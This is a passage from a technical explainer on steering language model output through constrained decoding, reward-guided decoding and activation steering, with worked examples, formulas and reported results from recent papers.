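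Li and colleagues tested this on functions that had moved to a new place in the TensorFlow library. A model with 6.7 billion parameters named the right function in 11% of cases with masking and 51% with backtracking. That dataset was built to expose the problem. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the gains across four models were 11 to 14 points, and on general programming tasks they were mostly below five points.

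Özgü and colleagues estimate $h$ from records that the masking software already keeps. Their method, SHIM, collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar and labels each one valid or invalid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of that prediction to each allowed token's logit.

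The simpler of the two full versions matched or beat masking on 12 of 14 grammars for binary-number formulas, and its average KL divergence was four to five times lower. It was slightly faster, at 2.5 seconds per output against 3.0, probably because it avoided some long detours. It did better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the other. SHIM needs enough valid examples to learn from, and only about four in 1,000 outputs would be valid for a format like the SQLite one.

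*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model under the constraint. For each input, the model generates four candidates under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model scores how likely each output is given the input, and how likely the input is given the output. The second score penalises outputs that are valid but carry little information. Training then makes the higher-scoring candidates more likely, without human-supplied correct answers.

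Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over masking with greedy decoding, across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model. But it did not always beat a longer search. At finding names in news text, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 when it kept three candidate outputs during the search, while the trained model scored 0.79 with greedy decoding. These scores measure answer quality. They don't show whether the proportions improved, because training deliberately changes the model's own distribution.

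All five methods return only valid outputs. They differ in what they cost and in how well they preserve the model's proportions.

| Method | Extra cost | Proportions of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | $1/h$ attempts per output on average | Exact |
| Markov chain sampling | One full or partial rewrite per step | Approach the exact ones as steps increase |
| Backtracking | Validity checks, and rewriting after dead ends | Exact among the outputs explored so far |
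| Parser-based correction | 1,000 outputs and up to five minutes of training per grammar | Approximate, with no guarantee |
| Training under the constraint | A reinforcement learning run per grammar | No guarantee |

### Whether formats harm reasoning

Most users want one correct answer and care little about proportions, so their main worry is that a format makes the model reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats could lower scores on reasoning tasks. It also found that they could help with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better on a medical diagnosis dataset when it had to answer in JSON. The software company dottxt replied the same year that the comparison was unfair.

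The 2024 claim does not distinguish the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of applying a mask during decoding. Lee and colleagues separated the two by running the same prompts with and without a mask. Six models with downloadable weights averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask was added. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing from the request alone. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask forced it to write XML, often because it filled the answer field with a placeholder.

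In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that the mask cannot do harm by itself. Their proof keeps the prompt, the format and the reasoning fixed and assumes that the format allows the correct answer. Masking divides that answer's probability by factors no greater than one, so it can only stay the same or rise. In their experiments, masking matched or beat unmasked decoding with the same prompt. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from masks that also carried information about the answer, such as the fact that it had exactly four letters.

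However, the proof treats every invalid output as a failure, and masking can shift probability from invalid outputs to wrong answers. In the PyTorch example, masking raised the probability of the correct function from 19.2% to 20.1%, as the proof requires, but it also raised the probability of `matrix_power`, a wrong answer, from 0.2% to 57.7%. If a person or program could have read the right answer despite a formatting error, masking can make the result worse. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in badly formatted outputs, which may be why they found that masking made results slightly worse.

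Contrary to Lee and colleagues, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes the loss to the decoding step rather than the request. Differences in software may explain part of the disagreement. Verma cites a survey in which one model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running models, with the same prompts and settings.

Task difficulty also matters, according to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026). On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy stayed at about 89% when the prompt requested detailed JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. When the prompt asked for the same details in ordinary prose, Haiku's accuracy fell only to 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains little of the drop. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, though the difference was only seven answers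 out of 133.

Fan's result for Haiku seems to conflict with that of Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model, but the formats were very different. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, the reasoning and the answer. Fan also asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, in instructions 1,774 characters long. Fan attributes much of Haiku's loss to answers cut off by the token limit. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high.

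Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and apply the format afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues found that it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation based on $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens. At each step, masking moves the distribution by a KL divergence of $\log(1/Z_t)$. If an unconstrained draft in the context raises $Z_t$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence falls from 2.3 to 0.1.

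Reformatting in a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues avoid most of that increase by switching the mask on partway through a single reply, which added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments. With this method, the clinic's model could write its full sentence to the patient and then fill in "Friday" for the scheduling program.

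## Guiding each token by a prediction of the finished text

A grammar cannot check whether the clinic's sentence to the patient is polite, reassuring or safe, because these qualities come in degrees and depend on the whole text. A developer can instead measure them with a reward $r(y)$, a number that a formula or another model assigns to a finished text $y$. The developer then tries to raise the reward while changing the model's writing as little as possible.

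### The ideal target

Let $p(y)$ be the original model's probability of writing $y$, and $q(y)$ the steered model's. The standard way to balance the two aims is to choose the $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the original. Reinforcement learning from human feedback pursues the same objective through training, whereas guided decoding changes only the next-token distribution.

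Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*), \qquad q^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $q^*$ sum to one. The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ is the best possible choice.

Suppose the model is six times as likely to write the clinic's casual draft as the formal revision, and the revision's reward is 0.4 higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward difference multiplies the revision's odds relative to the draft by $e^{0.8} = 2.2$, so the draft is still 2.7 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^4 = 55$, and the revision becomes nine times as likely as the draft.

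### The rule for one token

Nobody can compute $Z$ directly, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the target also implies a rule for each token. Let $W(s)$ be the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all the ways the original model might finish the text so far, $s$. Adding up the target's probabilities for every text that begins with $s$ followed by token $v$, and dividing by the total for every text that begins with $s$, gives

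$$q^*(v\mid s) = p(v\mid s)\,\frac{W(sv)}{W(s)}$$

The formula multiplies each token's original probability by the value of the future it leads to. A yes-or-no requirement is a special case. If $r$ is zero for texts that meet the requirement and minus infinity for the rest, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 or 0, $W$ is the success probability $h$, and the formula becomes the exact rule for formats.

Most practical methods use a simpler rule:

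$$q(v\mid s) \propto p(v\mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(sv)}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward if the original model finishes the text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is the best solution to a different problem, which balances expected reward against KL divergence separately at each token. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a tractable replacement for the target over whole texts.

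The two rules can disagree. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have $V = 0.5$, so the simpler rule treats them alike. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exact rule favours the uncertain token by a factor of 3.8, because later steps can still steer the text towards the reward of 1.

### Why the ending matters

Suppose a model is completing a patient's review of a clinic that begins "The waiting room looks". The model will write two more tokens, and the goal is a positive remark. After "pretty", the model writes "grim" 95% of the time and "nice" 5% of the time. After "not", it writes "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10% of the time.

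| First token | Model's probability | Positivity of the word alone | Chance of a positive ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretty | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

A judge that scores only the next word multiplies the probability of "pretty" (0.60) by 0.9 and that of "not" (0.40) by 0.2, which gives "pretty" 87% of the probability after rescaling. Suppose it then scores "nice" and "good" at 0.9 and "grim" and "bad" at 0.1. After "pretty", "grim" is still twice as likely as "nice". After "not", the judge raises "good" until it is as likely as "bad", which makes the remark negative more often. Overall, this guidance lowers the share of positive remarks from 39% to 34%.

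A judge that predicts the ending instead multiplies the 0.60 for "pretty" by 0.05 and the 0.40 for "not" by 0.90, which gives "not" a 92% chance after rescaling. If it also predicts the ending correctly at the second step, the result is "not bad" 92% of the time and "pretty nice" 8%. Every remark is positive, and the two keep their original ratio of 12 to 1.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, saw a similar difference when they steered GPT-2 towards topics such as space and politics. They gave each method a list of topic words and measured how often related words that were not on the list appeared. This score was 0.22 without steering, 0.14 with a fixed logit bias on the listed words, and 0.59 with FUDGE, which predicts whether the listed words will appear later. The fixed bias often made the model repeat the list. Human raters still called 49% of its texts on topic, but rated their fluency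 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for FUDGE's. One of FUDGE's texts about space mentions "a mysterious ship", where the unlisted word "ship" led naturally to the listed word "Earth".

### Estimating the value of an unfinished text

FUDGE estimates the success probability with a classifier that reads partial texts. Yang and Klein label each complete training text, then give the same label to every prefix of it. A formal sentence of ten tokens therefore provides ten training examples labeled "formal", from the first token alone to the full sentence. During generation, the classifier scores the model's 200 most likely next tokens, and the software multiplies each token's probability by that token's score.

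In a test that resembles the request to the clinic, Yang and Klein made translations of casual Spanish conversations more formal without losing the meaning. FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, stayed at about 22. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations raised formality to 0.97, but BLEU fell below 10. FUDGE's smaller change is much closer to "slightly more formal", but nobody chose its size. Yang and Klein mention that a multiplier on the classifier's output could adjust the strength, but they don't use one because it would depart from the probability rule.

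An ordinary classifier has to read the text once for every candidate token, which is why FUDGE stops at 200. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a class-conditional model, a language model that has learned to write in either of two classes, such as positive and negative. Bayes' rule turns its two sets of predictions into a classification:

$$P(c\mid s) = \frac{P(c)\,P(s\mid c)}{P(c)\,P(s\mid c)+P(\bar c)\,P(s\mid \bar c)}$$

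where $c$ is the wanted class and $\bar c$ the unwanted one. If the text so far fits both classes equally well, and "inform" has probability 0.20 in the formal class and 0.05 in the informal one, then choosing "inform" makes the text formal with probability 0.8. Two passes through the model, one for each class, give this figure for the whole vocabulary. The comparison also cancels whatever the classes share. A model trained on film reviews favours "cinematic" in both positive and negative reviews, so the word gets no advantage.

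DExperts (2021) uses the difference between two models directly. As Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of decoding methods, a token gains probability if an expert model finds it likely and an anti-expert finds it unlikely. To make text less toxic, the expert is a model trained on non-toxic text and the anti-expert one trained on toxic text. With logits $z^+$ and $z^-$ from these two models, the steered logit is

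$$z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

Proxy tuning (2024) applies the same idea to a large model that is costly to retrain. The expert is a small tuned model, and the anti-expert is the same model before tuning. If tuning raised the small model's logit for "inform" by one point, proxy tuning also adds one point to the large model's logit for that word.

In both methods, the difference can serve as an implicit predictor of the ending. Under the exact rule, the ratio of an ideally tuned model's probability for a token to the untuned model's is $W(sv)/W(s)$. Proxy tuning therefore uses the small model's estimate of the future, which is wrong wherever the large model would have continued differently.

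*PREADD* (2023) uses only one model. It subtracts the model's log-probabilities without an instruction from those with it, multiplies the difference by a chosen number, and adds the result to the log-probabilities without the instruction. A multiplier of 1 is ordinary prompting, and 2 doubles the instruction's effect on each token.

Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding learns the expected reward $V$ itself. One training version has the original model finish many texts and labels every partial text with the final reward, much as FUDGE does. The other requires the value of a partial text to equal the average value one token later. In the review example, the value at the start must be 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.39. This version can learn from existing texts, without new ones from the model.

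### When the predictions are poor

A value estimate is only useful if it ranks texts correctly. When Mudgal and colleagues tested their two predictors on pairs of complete responses, each agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71% for the reward model used to train them. Guiding every token with these predictors improved helpfulness and harmlessness only slightly.

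The evidence is mixed on whether short beginnings are harder to judge, as one would expect. Einbinder and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's activations to predict whether a reply would turn out safe. On one dataset, BeaverTails, it detected 53% of unsafe replies using scores from the first quarter of the text, 71% using the second quarter, and 59% using the last. On another dataset, scores from the first quarter were about as informative as scores from the last. Safety may be unusually easy to predict early, because a reply often begins by refusing or agreeing.

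Errors can also accumulate, because each token continues from what the model has already written. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if every value estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, the simpler rule can misplace up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability at one token. When $\eta = 0.1$, this limit is 10% at $\lambda = 2$ and 46% at $\lambda = 10$.

One remedy is a second form of controlled decoding that makes fewer decisions. The model writes several continuations of, for example, 32 tokens each, and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted value. This method substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, while token-by-token guidance did not. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse balance between quality and KL divergence. This is consistent with errors adding up over more decisions, but longer blocks also give the predictor more text to judge. Neither form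 matched best-of-K, in which the model writes $K$ complete responses and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

### Leaving good answers alone

The simpler rule adjusts every token, even in an answer that needed no correction. Some newer methods resample tokens instead. The version of CARDS (2025) tested by Einbinder and colleagues draws a token from the original model and always accepts it if its value exceeds a threshold, which rises as the reply gets longer. It may also accept a token below the threshold, but the chance falls as the gap widens. CARDS still changed every reply in their tests.

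Their own method, value-filtered decoding, uses a fixed threshold $c$ and rejects every token whose predicted chance of a safe ending is below it. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. If the predictions were perfect, there would be a limit on how many safe replies the filter could disturb. For a prompt that the original model answers safely with probability $p$, the share is at most

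$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.9$, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe replies, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 3%. Real predictions are imperfect, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by testing it on safe replies held back from training. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of disturbed safe replies, which determines the threshold.

The table gives results for HH-RLHF, a collection of prompts for testing helpfulness and harmlessness. Without steering, 84% of replies were harmless.

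| Limit on disturbed safe replies | Replies left unchanged | Replies judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 25% | 64% | 90% |
| 45% | 44% | 94% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% |
| 85% | 13% | 96% |

The most cautious setting left most replies unchanged but did not improve safety. The 45% setting removed more than half of the harmful replies and changed more than half of all replies. A language model judged harmlessness, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 91% of a sample of 280 replies.

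The filter can also make an individual reply worse. When someone asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the original model declined and suggested other topics, but the filtered model began to describe one. The filter is guaranteed to improve safety only on average over many replies, and only if the predictions are correct.

Einbinder and colleagues argue that a threshold tolerates prediction errors better than the simpler rule, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. They compared their threshold filter with controlled decoding 15 times, adding random noise to the predictions in all but three comparisons. The filter produced more harmless replies in 14 of the 15, but most of its lead was present without added noise. On one dataset, the largest amount of noise reduced the filter's score from 93.5% to 87.5% and left controlled decoding at 79.5%. The results therefore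 support the view that the filter is safer at the chosen settings, but not the claim that noise harms it less.

### When the expert is unsure

An expert model can be a poor guide on unfamiliar text. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in programming, where a small model trained on secure code guides a larger one. An earlier method, CoSec+, accepts the expert's proposed token if the larger model's probability for that token is more than 0.3 times the expert's. Otherwise, the larger model chooses the token.

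This rule makes the software more likely to accept a token when the expert gives it a low probability. Suppose the expert gives its proposal a probability of 0.02 and the larger model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 0.5, so the software accepts the token. If the expert gives a token 0.90 and the larger model gives it 0.20, the ratio is 0.22 and the software rejects it.

CoGATE adds a confidence check that the expert must pass before it can propose anything. One version requires the probability of the expert's most likely token to exceed a set threshold. The other uses entropy, which measures how widely the expert's probabilities are spread. When the expert fails the check, the larger model chooses alone.

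Hu and colleagues tested whether confidence predicts usefulness by stopping a model partway through programs and comparing 25 continuations with the expert's token to 25 without it. With a confidence threshold of 0.1, the expert did more harm than good on average. Thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7 worked best, and above 0.9 the expert had almost no influence.

Hu and colleagues also measured how often at least one of ten programs both worked and avoided a security flaw. Across six models, the entropy version beat CoSec+ by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The largest gain, from 44.2% to 56.8%, was on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The other version gave no gain on one model and a small loss on another. They chose the thresholds on a separate part of the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. A gate can also block an expert's correct predictions. On security flaws included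 in the expert's training, the smallest model's share of secure programs was 37.7% with the entropy version, compared with 56.4% with CoSec+.

### Flawed rewards

Even perfect predictions of the reward cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. The target distribution multiplies a text's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so it amplifies the reward model's errors along with its correct scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, a text whose reward is 0.3 too high becomes about 20 times as likely as it should be.

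Length is a common example. Mudgal and colleagues found that guiding a model towards helpful and harmless replies also made the replies longer. When they added a penalty to keep the length constant, the replies won fewer comparisons against the original model's. Part of the original gain therefore depended on length, either because the extra words helped or because the judge, another language model, preferred longer answers. With the clinic sentence, a reward for helpfulness could lead the model to add advice nobody requested.

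A larger $\beta$ limits this problem by keeping the steered model close to the original. Mudgal and colleagues considered only KL divergences below 10 for a whole response, because earlier research had found clear signs of overfitting to the reward above that. For comparison, choosing the best of 50 responses produces a divergence of at most 2.9.

### The cost of looking ahead

Guidance requires extra computation for every token or block. GeDi increased the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds when a model with 345 million parameters guided one with 1.5 billion. Value-filtered decoding draws more candidates only after it rejects one, so the extra computation depends on how often it does so. On HH-RLHF, it generated 69 tokens per second at the setting most cautious about rejecting candidates and 45 at the least cautious.

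Choosing between blocks takes as much computation as writing all the candidates, but it can take less than best-of-K. When the goal was longer replies, Mudgal and colleagues got about the same result from 6 candidates per block as from 50 complete responses. The user can also start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-K has to finish every response before it shows one.

Developers can train a predictor once and use it with several models. Mudgal and colleagues trained one for a small PaLM 2 model and used it with larger versions, where block-by-block guidance performed about as well as best-of-K. Token-by-token methods such as FUDGE and GeDi can also work with a new model without retraining, but only if that model splits text into the same tokens as the guiding model.

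## Steering by adding a vector to the model's activations

In activation steering, a developer adds a vector to the residual stream partway through the model, and the remaining layers work with the altered stream. This changes how the model computes token scores, whereas a logit bias or a guiding classifier changes the scores after the model has computed them. To build the steering vector, the developer compares the model's activations on texts that have the wanted property with its activations on texts that lack it.

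### The recipe

To make the clinic's answers more formal, a developer would take five steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples, such as 100 patients' questions, each with a formal answer and a casual answer that gives the same facts.
2. Run every example through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the activations for the formal answers and subtract the average for the casual ones.
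4. Multiply this difference by a number, the steering strength.
5. Add the result to the residual stream at the same layer for every token the model generates.

Step 3 gives the method its name, difference of means. In the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), $b_j$ is the activation for one of $n_B$ formal answers and $a_i$ the activation for one of $n_A$ casual answers:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i a_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

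Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token position and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the output towards casual text. Developers usually pick the layer by trying several on held-out examples.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. Two formal answers give the activations (3, 4) and (5, 6), and two casual answers give (3, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (4, 5) and (3, 2), so $v$ is (1, 3). If the stream is at (2, 1) and the strength is 0.6, steering adds (0.6, 1.8) and moves it to (2.6, 2.8).

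Suppose the first dimension tracks length and the second tracks formality, although real streams don't have such tidy axes. The formal examples were longer, so the vector also pushes towards longer text, even though length was supposed to stay the same. Pairs of equal length would have avoided this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tries to correct the vector afterwards by keeping only the part that lies along a few directions computed from the contrasting activations.

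Choosing the strength is a separate problem. The typical length of the residual stream differs between layers and models, so a vector of length 4 is a 10% push where the typical length is 40 and a 1% push where it is 400. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports this ratio, the relative strength, along with the raw multiplier.

### Where the method came from

The term "steering vector" dates from 2022 and at first had a narrower meaning. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) recounts that it originally meant a vector that made a model write one exact sentence under greedy decoding. The 2022 researchers trained such vectors for 256 texts on a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They also subtracted the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones, and used the difference to change the sentiment of new text.

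Three methods from 2023 used recorded activations instead, so they did not need to train a vector for each text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises how they differ. Activation addition subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another and adds the result at one token position. Inference-time intervention acts on individual attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, and shifts their activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones. Representation engineering runs principal component analysis on the activation differences from a set of prompt pairs to find their main direction. That direction can also be used to detect the property being steered, because the size of an activation's component along it indicates how strongly the property is present.

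Contrastive activation addition (preprint 2023, conference 2024) averages the activation differences over many pairs and adds the resulting vector at every generated token. This is the five-step recipe above, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages when the pairs are matched.

### A vector added just before the output

Suppose the layer in the two-dimensional example is the model's last. Normalisation aside, the model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final vector by that token's row of the unembedding matrix, $U$. Steering therefore changes the logits to

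$$U(x+\alpha v) = Ux + \alpha\,Uv$$

The second term does not depend on the text so far. It adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, so a steering vector at this point acts like a logit bias on every token. The rows of $U$ in the table are chosen so that the stream at (2, 1) gives the four verbs their earlier logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Row of $U$ | Bias from steering | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
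|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell | (2, −1) | −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.644 | 0.243 |
| call | (1, 0) | +0.6 | 2.6 | 0.237 | 0.296 |
| inform | (0, 1) | +1.8 | 2.8 | 0.087 | 0.362 |
| notify | (−0.5, 1) | +1.5 | 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.099 |

"Inform" is now the most likely verb, but "call" has also become more likely. No two-dimensional vector can raise "inform" without changing the proportions of the other three. To give "tell" and "call" the same bias, the vector's two numbers must be equal, and then "inform" gets that bias too. Real models have the same limitation. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions for about 128,000 tokens, so no vector can produce most combinations of biases. But the developer doesn't have to list every formal word, with and without a capital letter, because the unembedding matrix supplies a bias for each one.

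The same relation shows how far a small vector moves the next-token distribution. A derivation in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) implies that the KL divergence is about half the variance of the biases, with each token weighted by its probability. Doubling a small vector therefore roughly quadruples the divergence.

Normalisation complicates this, because most current models rescale the final vector to a standard size before they compute the logits. In the example, steering lengthens the vector from 2.24 to 3.82, so rescaling shrinks the original text's contribution to the scores by 41%, which has the same effect on that contribution as raising the temperature to 1.7. A large steering vector can therefore outweigh information already in the stream, including the fact that the patient will hear by Friday.

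Researchers also interpret a vector by finding the tokens whose rows in the unembedding matrix point in the most similar direction. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), the closest matches for a last-layer vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning included "To" and "So", words that often begin a step in a solution.

### A vector added earlier

A vector added at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear operations before it affects the logits. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs the amount by which the second number in the stream exceeds 4, or zero if it doesn't. A strength of 0.6 raises that number from 1 to 2.8, so the neuron's output stays at zero. A strength of 1.2 raises it to 4.6, for an output of 0.6, and a strength of 1.8 raises it to 6.4, for an output of 2.4. The output therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the strength. A real model has thousands of neurons in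 each layer, and attention also copies the altered activations to later tokens.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured how vectors trained at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B changed the final layer's activations. The average change was similar for vectors at most layers, but different for the vector at the last layer. The vectors' shared training goal may explain part of the similarity, and an average can hide large differences between prompts.

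*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) shows that logits can help in choosing which layer to steer. The method multiplies a middle layer's activations by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and checks whether the target token scores highly. Across models, the rank correlation between this measure and steering success at each layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. But the test requires a target token, and no single token represents formality.

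Skipping the remaining layers can also give puzzling results. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems. The vector for layer 30 of 32 matched linking words such as "because" and "therefore", which makes sense for explaining a solution, but the vector for layer 2 matched programming terms. Thirty more layers transform the layer 2 vector before the model produces its logits, so the programming terms may have little to do with the vector's effect.

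*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that adding two steering vectors doesn't always combine their effects. According to the hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, so adding two directions combines two concepts. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each produced a different behaviour, such as negative sentiment, when used alone. Added together, they produced an unrelated third behaviour. He trained the vectors to do this, so the experiment shows that such pairs exist but not that they are common. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but someone who adds a formality vector and a brevity vector still has to test the pair together.

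### Vectors trained by gradient descent

A difference of means measures how the model's average activations differ when it reads two kinds of text. The calculation doesn't test whether adding that difference makes the model write one kind. Alternative methods also change the residual stream, but try to find a better direction or replace addition with a better operation.

| Method | What it needs | What it does to the stream |
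|---|---|---|
| Trained vector | Examples of the wanted output, and training | Adds a fixed vector |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | An autoencoder trained on that model | Adds one of its directions |
| Single neuron | A way to find a suitable neuron | Adds that neuron's output vector |
| Linear map | A direction, and a vector that measures the stream | Adds the direction by an amount that depends on the stream |
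| Rotation | Two directions that define a plane | Turns the stream within that plane and keeps its length |

Training addresses the problem directly. With the model's own weights frozen, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the vector so that the steered model becomes more likely to produce the wanted text. Hewitt's version also penalises KL divergence, to discourage unrelated changes. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), the goal is to imitate a teacher model. The training minimises

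$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\delta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is now the text so far, $p_T$ is the teacher's next-token distribution, and $p_\delta$ is that of the frozen model with the vector $\delta$ added.

The link to logit bias suggests that a single vector should imitate the teacher less well when it is added near the output. A fixed vector added at the last layer favours the same tokens at every step, but a vector added earlier passes through more layers, which can make it favour different tokens in different contexts.

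Hewitt states that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and damage the quality of the text less, citing two earlier comparisons and one of his own. Training a vector takes more computation, because the effect of each adjustment has to be traced back through the model. A trained vector is also specific to its training goal, and it can score well on that goal without matching any concept a person would recognise.

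Good steering directions are not interchangeable. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained three vectors in turn at the same layer, each at right angles to the earlier ones, and found that accuracy fell with each new vector. Earlier work, however, had found that such alternatives could perform about equally well.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few parts:

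$$x \approx c + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, each $d_k$ is the direction for one feature, and $f_k$ is how active that feature is. Most of the $f_k$ are zero for any one token. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as legal language, so this method provides a list of directions to choose from.

There are two ways to steer with an autoencoder. The first raises $f_k$ and replaces the stream with the autoencoder's new sum. That sum is only approximate, so the replacement alters the stream even if no feature is changed. For example, the autoencoder might rewrite (2, 1) as (1.9, 1.2). *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses the second way, which avoids that error by adding $\alpha d_k$ to the original stream.

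The developer still has to find the right feature. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, selects the features whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples. This requires the same kind of contrasting examples as a difference of means, as well as an autoencoder that fits the model, which takes a lot of compute to train. *Where Steering Signals Come From* used public autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models, but left this method out of its tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because it found no suitable one.

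In 2025, features did poorly against simple alternatives on AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of that result in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). With a better procedure for selecting and labelling features, they came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Features therefore did poorly in the original test at least partly because the wrong ones were chosen. Their procedure is supervised, though, so it loses some of the appeal of a ready-made catalogue of features.

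### Single neurons

The model already contains a large set of vectors that it adds to the stream. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector, and the MLP's contribution to the stream is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's current activation:

$$m = \sum_j a_j\, w_j$$

Steering with neuron $j$ means adding $\alpha w_j$ whether or not the text would have activated the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on models with downloadable weights and found that it worked about as well as trained methods. The vectors need no further training and no labelled examples.

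Steering with a single neuron still requires choosing it from many thousands, which Shone and Dunlap did with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They based the choice on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and estimates of the words its output vector promotes. The selection therefore relies on another model's judgement instead of labelled data.

Researchers had largely given up on neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. The companion article *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the model's activations instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts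 at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

Someone steering with this neuron's output vector could easily choose the wrong sign, because the neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative. The model then adds the opposite of the output vector, so a positive steering strength would push away from "John".

Output vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This suggests that a neuron found at one layer could be useful for steering at another, despite all the processing in between.

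### Linear maps

All the methods so far add the same vector to the stream whatever it contains. A linear map can change the size of the push. In its simplest form, it uses two vectors:

$$x' = x + (s\cdot x)\,d$$

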